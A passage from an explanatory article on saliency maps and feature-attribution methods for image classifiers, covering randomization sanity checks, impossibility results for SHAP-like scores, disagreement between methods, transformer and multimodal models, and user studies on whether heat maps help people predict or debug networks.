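| Grad-CAM | passes |
| SmoothGrad | changes substantially when the labels are random |
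| Guided Backprop | fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fails |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | mixed |

Guided Backprop computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. It supplies the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. The bird was still visible in its maps after several steps of scrambling, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map.

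Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving outline to the multiplication of the gradient by the input. A black pixel stored as zero makes the product zero whatever the gradient, so a white digit on a black background remains visible even when the gradient is random. Edges can also appear without this multiplication. In a one-layer network with a random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby detectors are active. That pattern is the same all over a clear sky and changes at the edge of a wing.

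The failure of Guided Grad-CAM casts doubt on an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which online workers used its maps to recognise the more accurate of two networks. The networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, had different architectures. Because a map can reflect a network's architecture without reflecting its training, the workers may have responded to differences in architecture.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LIME, but *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports the weight test's results for LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also queries the network on altered copies of the image. Once all the weights were random, the network's answer no longer depended on which patches were visible, so both methods gave every patch the same score. LIME passes the test because it uses only the network's answers.

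### What the test proves

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. One dataset Adebayo and colleagues used consists of single handwritten digits on a blank background. A faithful map of a trained network highlights the digit. But an untrained network also responds mainly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, so a faithful map of that network looks much the same.

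Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the maps of trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image combined an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test on this task. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than a score over many images. These are stronger evidence that the original test can be unfair to a method than that Guided Backprop is reliable.

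Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test gives high scores to maps that change, and random noise always changes. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would score extremely well, and plain gradients may score well partly because they are noisy. Binder and colleagues also covered the regions that each method ranked highest with patches from a blurred copy of the image and recorded how the network's answer changed. Guided Backprop and LRP did much better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Several members of the team had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in this result, but their point about noise doesn't depend on the result.

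They add that scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map stays dark over the lake before and after the scrambling. This argument no longer holds once every layer is random, and Guided Backprop's maps hardly changed even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still holds in that case.

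Failing a randomization test is a reason to distrust a method on that kind of image, but passing shows only that the network has some influence on the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Results also vary between networks. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, randomizing the final layer gave Grad-CAM maps that had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. The correlation for SmoothGrad was 0.75, and it rose to 0.81 when the next block was randomized too. With the whole network randomized, the correlations were 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad.

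### How a linear fit misleads

An explanation can depend entirely on the network's answers and still misdescribe them. The network in the earlier LIME example gives a wolf score of 0.9 when the snow and the face are both visible and 0.1 otherwise. If all copies count equally, LIME gives each region a weight of 0.4. A reader would expect hiding the snow to lower the score by 0.4, but the score drops by 0.8. The reader would also expect hiding the face as well to lower it by another 0.4, but it stays at 0.1.

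Now compare a second network that needs only one of the two regions:

| | Needs both regions | Needs either region |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score with only the snow visible | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score with only the face visible | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score with neither visible | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LIME's weight for each region | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SHAP's score for each region | 0.4 | 0.4 |
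| Actual drop without the snow | 0.8 | 0 |

The two networks get the same explanation, although removing the snow sharply lowers the score of only one. Giving more weight to copies near the original, as LIME normally does, helps a little. With the weights from the earlier example, each region gets 0.5 in the first network and 0.3 in the second, still far from the actual drops of 0.8 and 0 when the snow is removed. Showing users how well the line fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would help more. The evenly weighted fit accounts for only two-thirds of the variation in either network's scores, so users would at least know that the explanation is missing something.

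### Repeated runs and the choice of patches

LIME can also give different explanations of the same prediction. A photograph with 50 patches has more than a quadrillion possible copies, and LIME tries only a small random sample of them. Another run draws different copies, so two patches with similar weights can swap ranks. Using a larger sample reduces this random error in the weights. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate.

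The number of altered copies LIME needs depends on the input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used 3,000 copies for table rows and 500 for sentences in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. For photographs, they saw no significant change beyond 50 copies, but they used existing object outlines as patches, which probably produced far fewer patches than LIME's usual division.

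More sampling doesn't fix a bad choice of patches. Suppose a network gives a wolf score of 0.9 if any snow is visible and 0.1 if none is. If all the snow is in one patch, LIME gives that patch a weight of 0.8. If the same snow is split into ten patches, each one matters only when the other nine are hidden, which happens in one copy out of 512. An evenly weighted fit then gives each patch 0.8/512, or about 0.0016, so the snow almost disappears from the explanation even though the network and the photograph are the same. SHAP would give each of the ten patches 0.08, so the total for the snow would still be 0.8.

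### Models and explanations built to mislead

A dishonest developer can also exploit the fact that altered copies often look different from real inputs. A photograph with grey patches doesn't look like an ordinary photograph, and a loan application with shuffled entries may describe a person who couldn't exist. The developer can therefore build a model that detects altered copies and sends them to a harmless part, while a (separate) part that uses race handles real applicants. LIME and SHAP mostly query the harmless part, so their explanations wrongly indicate that the model ignores race. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2020. Gradient maps don't need altered copies, but other researchers have found ways to manipulate them too.

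An explanation can also mislead when the model has no such trick in it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

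The model was itself a short list of if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. For the others, they generated three further rule lists as explanations. Each agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of test cases. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see one of the four lists and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
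|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Second explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 88% |

The exact percentages are rough because there were only about ten people per list, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. Participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

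The trick works because different features can carry the same information. If two features always have the same value, swapping one for the other in a rule doesn't change its predictions, so an explanation can match every prediction and still use the wrong feature. LIME also optimises for agreement with the model's outputs, but the study tested only rule lists that covered the whole model, not LIME or heat maps.

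Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest interactive explanation as a remedy. Six other students could use a tool that answered questions about the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The sample is tiny, and the comparison changes both the format and the content of the explanations, because the interactive tool could show race and gender, while the most misleading fixed explanations had deliberately left them out.

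### What SHAP scores can't settle

The two wolf networks with identical SHAP scores illustrate a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction on some baseline inputs.
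- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

Suppose a loan model uses only income. It gives one applicant a 70% chance of approval, and the baseline applicants average 40%. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to this difference, so income scores +30 points. The applicant can't learn from this score whether earning slightly more would help, because it is +30 whether the chance of approval rises or falls with income at that point. The score measures the difference from the baseline applicants, who may earn far more or far less.

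The theorem concerns someone who looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". If specificity and sensitivity are the chances of recognising each behaviour correctly in the worst case, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

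The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a family that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the family of ordinary neural networks does. Under these conditions, for any combination of local behaviour and score, some model in the family has both.

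The theorem describes the worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues found some evidence against this. For one very simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether attribution could show which direction to change a feature, or whether the feature mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method performed close to chance.

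The image experiment treated single pixels as features, so its result is weaker evidence about LIME than it seems. Few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets brighter, and a method could get that wrong while still correctly showing that the snow matters.

The theorem leaves some questions answerable. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and all these methods work on linear models. More usefully, anyone who can run the model can change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for testing whether a model responds to a feature by trying n random values of it:

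sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, δ is how far the feature moves, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, the test finds a real effect at least 90% of the time with 22 queries, and it never raises a false alarm. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. In the paper's example, testing a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray takes about 20,000 queries.

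### When the methods disagree

People often run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when the results differed in the top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

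Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables. On news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

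In some of these disagreements, both methods are correct. Once the wolf score has levelled off, a tiny change to the image doesn't affect it, so a gradient of zero is correct. A large SHAP score is also correct, because it measures the difference from a blank image. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. LIME and KernelSHAP query the network in much the same way, and in the table of wolf networks they agree perfectly on weights that predict the wrong drop in score.

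*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Roughly, if two features carry the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either. Retraining a model may therefore change which feature a faithful ranking puts first, so a ranking that never changes will be wrong about some of the models.

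People have no good way to settle disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, most of whom used explanation methods, pairs of explanations for a model of reoffending risk and asked which they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Going by intuition is particularly risky because, in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, the explanation that law students found most acceptable hid the model's use of race.

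*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree. This would be easier for users, but agreement wouldn't by itself show that the explanation was right.

### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, the older design for which researchers developed Grad-CAM. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including LIME, on eight networks of both kinds. The methods that did best on convolutional networks did not reliably do best on transformers. *HiLRP* (2026), which introduces a new method, found that each of 14 earlier ones failed on at least one family of networks.

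Both studies also criticised a standard measure of faithfulness, which checks whether hiding the pixels with high scores lowers the network's output. Many transformers cope well with missing patches, so their output barely changes whichever pixels are hidden. In *HiLRP*, the measure ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085 across methods, too narrow a range to distinguish good methods from bad. The usual alternative checks whether the map highlights the labelled object, but this gives low scores to faithful maps of networks that use the background.

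Multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, have done worse in at least one medical test. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) took models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged, greyed out each of 256 image patches in turn, and recorded how much the answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with heat maps of the model's attention. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, the correlations were −0.098, −0.050 and −0.168, so the bright areas were, if anything, slightly less important than the rest. On another set of X-rays, the correlations were about +0.06. Integrated Gradients did no better than attention.

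A fourth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.137, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the X-ray. A heat map over the lungs is misleading if the model hardly used the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. This contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the map's brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases for one classifier and 39.7% for a fine-tuned MedGemma with its best method. The patch-hiding results are stronger evidence that the heat maps are unfaithful.

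Methods designed for multimodal models can do better. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes one and compares it with CAM on everyday photographs. In one model, removing the tenth of the image that the new method ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the right word by 1.205, compared with 0.871 for CAM's top tenth. In another model, the drops were 1.043 for the new method and 0.164 for CAM. The new method was therefore better at finding regions that the models used, at least for naming objects.

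### Checking an explanation, or doing without one

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these results, because Grad-CAM and LIME do depend on the network, and even an inexact map can suggest something worth checking. If Selvaraju and colleagues' maps of the doctor-and-nurse network had been wrong, counting the men and women in the training data would probably have exposed the error. The danger is greatest when people treat a map as a finding without checking it this way.

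Checking an explanation also requires a definite question. "What mattered?" has several correct answers. For example, when a score has levelled off, the gradient and SHAP can give different answers that are both correct. A more definite question is "Would the classifier still answer 'wolf' if the snow were grass?", which has a single answer that anyone can find by editing the photograph and running the classifier again. Greying out the snow is a slightly different test, since the classifier may react to the grey.

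Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) and recommends using models that people can read directly for serious decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched a black-box model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. She also disputes the common view that readable models are much less accurate, provided the data consist of meaningful features such as age and criminal record.

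Lakkaraju and Bastani's study unexpectedly supports this argument. Their biased model was a readable list of rules, and nine in ten of the people who read the rules rejected it. The explanations misled people into trusting it. But the argument is harder to make for images, because a photograph has no short list of meaningful features and nobody can read a rule about 50,000 pixels.

Some researchers have tried to build image networks that are easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer designed to show how much each image patch contributes to the answer, and its maps changed a great deal when the researchers scrambled its weights. Built-in maps still need careful testing. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes another transformer with a built-in map. After full scrambling, the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped with the original by only 10.9%, about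 what chance would produce. The map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 out of 1, which looks like a clear failure, but the map was so smooth that the cosine hardly changed. Even a built-in map that passes every test shows only where the evidence is. A person looking at a bright patch of snow still has to work out whether the network used its colour, its texture or the paw prints in it.

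## Do people understand a network better after seeing its saliency maps?

A person looking at a heat map has to work out from a coloured patch what the network is doing. Researchers have tested this ability by asking people to predict a network's answers, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or decide whether it has a fault. The results depend heavily on the task and the method. In the experiments by Akula and colleagues, for example, saliency maps didn't help people predict a body-part detector's answers, but LIME more than doubled non-experts' scores on an ordinary image classifier.

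### Predicting the network's answers

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would report a cat or a horse in a new photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants first studied 12 similar ones along with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported one that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps for the examples. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so people had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

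People who saw saliency maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045). Guessing would give 50%. The maps made no difference to how confident people were.

Participants expected the network to be right far more often than it was. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct results, but only 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that people who had maps predicted 49.2% of the false reports and 43.8% of the misses. Since half of the participants had maps, the rest must have predicted about 45% and 30%. Both halves scored about 79% on the photographs that the network got right. So nearly all of the small gain from maps came from the network's errors, where understanding matters most, although people with maps still did no better than chance on those. This breakdown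 rests on only eight photographs, and the study wasn't designed to compare types of error.

The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Participants listed features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. Low contrast and poor lighting are properties of the whole photograph, so a map can't easily show that the network is sensitive to them and may draw attention away from them.

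Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 people. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new ones without any maps, and did this three times. There were three tasks:

- A new version of the husky and wolf test, with a network that relied on the background.
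- Leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong about half of the photographs, so recognising the animal didn't help. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the network at all. These are the average scores over the three rounds, with an asterisk where a method did significantly better than no map:

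| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching parts | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

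(Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the network's score drops.)

The husky result is stronger evidence than the original test by Ribeiro and colleagues, which had no separate group without explanations. General suspicion of the network can't explain the result, because participants had to predict which label the network would give. The extra attention that any coloured map might attract can't explain it either, because the maps of eye-catching parts didn't help.

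No method was reliably the best, though. The plain gradient was among the least useful for huskies and the most useful for leaves, and no method helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues used the standard check, hiding the highest-ranked pixels, to test whether the fox maps were less faithful, but faithfulness didn't explain the difference between tasks. In the two tasks where maps helped, the methods that scored best on faithfulness were among the least useful to people.

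### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In practice, people usually see the network's answer and have to decide whether to believe it. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 laypeople a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map, while others saw the three most similar training photographs from the class the network had chosen. As in the study by Colin and colleagues, one group's maps were unrelated to the network and came from a program that marks the main object in any photograph.

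| Shown with the label and confidence | 1,000 kinds of object | 120 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

(Extremal Perturbation searches for the parts of the image that best support the label.)

The network labelled a third of the photographs correctly, a third were ordinary photographs that it mislabelled, and a third had been altered slightly to fool it. Heat maps made little difference for everyday objects. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse when they saw Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs than when they saw only the network's confidence.

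Heat maps looked better when Nguyen and colleagues estimated the results for the usual mix of unaltered photographs. For everyday objects, automatically accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence cutoff would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw heat maps did up to 4 percentage points better. But people who saw the maps of the main object also improved. Perhaps any map helps people find the relevant object in a cluttered scene, in which case the gain doesn't show that they learned anything about the network.

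One of the study's examples shows why similar photographs helped. The network had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have done if the label had been right. The three training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater didn't have. In a follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps 68.0%.

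The group shown similar photographs had the best result on unaltered dog photographs, 82.9%, but on altered ones the similar photographs made people more likely to accept a wrong breed. Many of these examples showed dogs that looked almost the same as the one people were judging, and a layperson couldn't tell them apart.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) also hid the labels, so participants had to judge from the explanation rather than from what they knew about the class. They ran 19 small studies of heat maps and other visual explanations, with 950 participants in total. In one task, people saw a single Grad-CAM map and said whether they thought the network's prediction was correct. For bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. That difference of 5.2 percentage points is barely above the zero expected from someone who can't tell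 correct predictions from wrong ones. For everyday objects, the difference was 15.6 points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. Participants could barely tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but they all saw explanations, so the study can't establish that the explanations caused the trust. People may simply assume a network is right unless something looks odd, as they seem to have done in the cat and horse study.

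In another task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of one bird photograph, each for a different species, and picked the map for the correct species. They picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had been right, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the cases where the network was wrong, they could still identify the species it had chosen 53.6% of the time. People could therefore learn something about the network's choice from the maps, but this didn't help them notice that the choice was wrong.

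Participants also overestimated how well they understood the explanations. They rated their understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered it when they learned their scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which is unreliable. This objection matters less for the task with four maps, where each choice was either right or wrong.

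### Finding a fault in the model

A developer may want to know whether a model is fit for use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to imagine testing animal classifiers for a company that sold them. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. One model worked properly, while others had learned from wrong labels, had a scrambled top layer, were tested on breeds missing from their training data, or relied on the background.

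Participants rejected the models whose labels were visibly wrong and gave the labels as their main reason. They rarely mentioned the maps. Relying on the labels is sensible if you can recognise the dog, but it means the maps added little.

The model that relied on the background was a better test of the maps. Its median rating was 2 with plain gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The working model's medians were 4, 4 and 3. Most participants said that the faulty model's maps didn't highlight what they expected. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify faulty models using attributions. That seems too strong here, because with two of the three methods the faulty model's median was two points lower, and people named the map as the reason. But some participants still recommended the model, and the study had no comparison group without maps.

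The same lead author's next study tested whether it matters if people already suspect the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave 200 people a similar rating task with a dog classifier. They warned one group that the model might be using a false cue, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The table gives the median ratings:

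| Explanation | Working model, no warning | Working model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad saliency maps lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so people hesitated but didn't reject it. The warning made no difference to the SmoothGrad group. Only the group that had both the warning and TCAV, which measures the influence of a named concept, gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. But TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has already thought of.

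### Known and unknown faults

Unsuspected faults are harder to find partly because testers may not look at the inputs that would reveal them. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to every X-ray in the pre-puberty group, which the network learned to use. A tester who suspects this can gather X-rays with the tag, ask for maps for the pre-puberty group, and see that they highlight the tag. Without that suspicion, the tester may look only at X-rays that don't have the tag, so the maps can't highlight it.

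Even a highlighted tag isn't good evidence that the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. They did this for a network that relied on the tag and for another that ignored it:

| Method and task | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
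| SmoothGrad, hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad, knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad, dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient, hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Plain gradient, knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradient, dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dogs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, so a tester who saw a bright tag could easily conclude that a working network was faulty. This supports the objection in *Feature salience* that attribution methods highlight features because they stand out. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed which networks relied on the tag by adding it to other images and checking whether the answer changed.

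When the false cue was a slight blur in the background rather than a mark that a person could spot, the maps didn't reliably reveal it, even to someone who knew where to look.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether maps contain any sign of an unknown cue. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and working networks on images without the tag, and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert anyone. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or nearly weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. However, a tester would need a working copy of the network to notice such a difference by eye, and anyone who had one would use it instead of the faulty network.

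The researchers who used heat maps to find the accidental fault in the doctor-and-nurse network already suspected a problem because its test accuracy was poor. Someone who sees a few maps without that warning would find it harder to spot such a fault.

### Maps show where, but not what

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps didn't help with foxes because a map shows where the network's evidence is but not what that evidence is. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the network might be using their length, their shape, the colour of the fur or the dark edge, and the map would look the same in each case. In the husky task, the location was enough, because once people saw that the background mattered, they could tell snow from grass.

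To test this, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions were very similar. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. For example, the husky network followed a rule that can be stated in one word, while the fox network may not have had any rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 photographs, whatever explanation they were shown.

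A saliency map shows which region of an image mattered to the network but not what in that region mattered, so people supply a reason of their own. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how people notice the brightest region, work out what is in it, and interpret it using what they know about the subject, the model and the explanation method. Alqaraawi and colleagues give an example in which a map for "train" highlights lines under the train. The map doesn't show whether the network recognises rails, as a viewer would naturally conclude, or responds to any set of parallel edges. In another photograph, the network wrongly detected a train where there were only edges that looked like rails.

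### Projecting one's own beliefs onto the network

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They propose that people initially expect a network to answer as they would themselves. When people see a heat map, they compare it with the regions that *they* would have marked to justify each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose regions match best. In symbols,

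P(answer | map) ∝ P(answer) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

where P(answer) is what the person expected before seeing the map. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the map matches the regions that the person would mark for that answer. λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts.

Suppose a photograph shows a husky pulling a sled, and a person is 80% sure that the network will label it "husky" rather than "dog sled". The map highlights the ropes and the sled. Its similarity to what the person would mark is 0.3 for "husky" and 0.7 for "dog sled". With λ = 5, the two products are 0.8 × exp(−3.5) = 0.024 and 0.2 × exp(−1.5) = 0.045, so the person is now 35% sure of "husky".

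If the alternative is "wolf", the model predicts that the map will make no difference, because most people would mark the animal for either answer. The two similarities are then equal, and the person remains 80% sure. This could explain why maps help so little with foxes, birds and dog breeds, where a layperson would mark the same places for every class.

To test the model, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which a network had misclassified. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One group of 46 people saw saliency maps, and another group of 41 did not. Yang and colleagues obtained the similarities from other participants, who outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label.

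People without maps predicted that the network would give the correct label 73% of the time. Maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. If the maps had only made people more suspicious of every answer, the loss would have been about as large as the gain, so people learned something about when the network failed. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), an earlier study of the same idea, also found that saliency maps made people more willing to think that a classifier might be wrong.

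The benefit depends on how often the network fails. The network was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs in this study, so the average gain was 8 points. With the same 14-point gain on errors and 3-point loss on correct answers, a network that was right 90% of the time would give an average loss of about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3). The break-even accuracy is about 82%. These figures are rough because the estimates are uncertain. Even with an average loss, a person may gladly accept a little more doubt about right answers to catch more wrong ones. The effect also varied a great deal between photographs. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the network less well with the map than without it.

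The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how well people predicted the network on each photograph. This correlation doesn't show how well the model captures the effect of the maps. Part of it arises because the model starts from the real answers of the group without maps, and some photographs are easier than others with or without a map. In a more direct test that Yang and colleagues had planned in advance, the full model predicted people's answers significantly better than one that ignored the maps (p = .006). It also did better than a version that compared the map and the drawings in a less psychologically realistic way. The study used only one network and one type of heat map, which was neither Grad-CAM nor LIME.

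A small pilot study is consistent with the idea that people judge explanations by how well they match their own reasons. Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, cut photographs of seven everyday objects down to the regions that LIME or a person had chosen as the reason for a label. Participants rated their trust in the classifier at 3.83 out of 5 with the regions chosen by people and 2.99 with LIME's, a difference of about 28%, although they were told to assume that an algorithm had chosen both. Some said they expected explanations to match their intuition. The abstract reports a 79% difference in trust, but that figure matches the difference between right and wrong labels (3.89 against 2.17).

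Only 15 of the 20 participants returned the questionnaire, and all of them were researchers at one institute, so this is weak evidence. More usefully, the people who chose the regions often said that what mattered was several parts together, or how the parts were arranged, which a set of patches can't show.

The tasks in which maps helped are mostly those in which knowing the location was enough:

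| Task | What people needed to learn | Effect of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | That the background mattered | large gain with Grad-CAM |
| Two leaf families | Which part of the leaf to look at | moderate gain |
| Cat or horse detection | Which parts of the animal mattered | small gain |
| Kit fox or red fox | Which detail of two similar animals mattered | no gain |
| Right or wrong dog breed | Which detail separates similar breeds | no gain, or a loss |
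| Faulty dog classifier, no warning | That something other than the dog mattered | doubt, but no rejection |

The last row doesn't fit the pattern, because when the cue was a visible mark, the location alone should have revealed the fault. People may not have known what a good map looks like, or they may have seen that the labels were right and decided the model worked well enough to sell.

### What newer studies ask people to do

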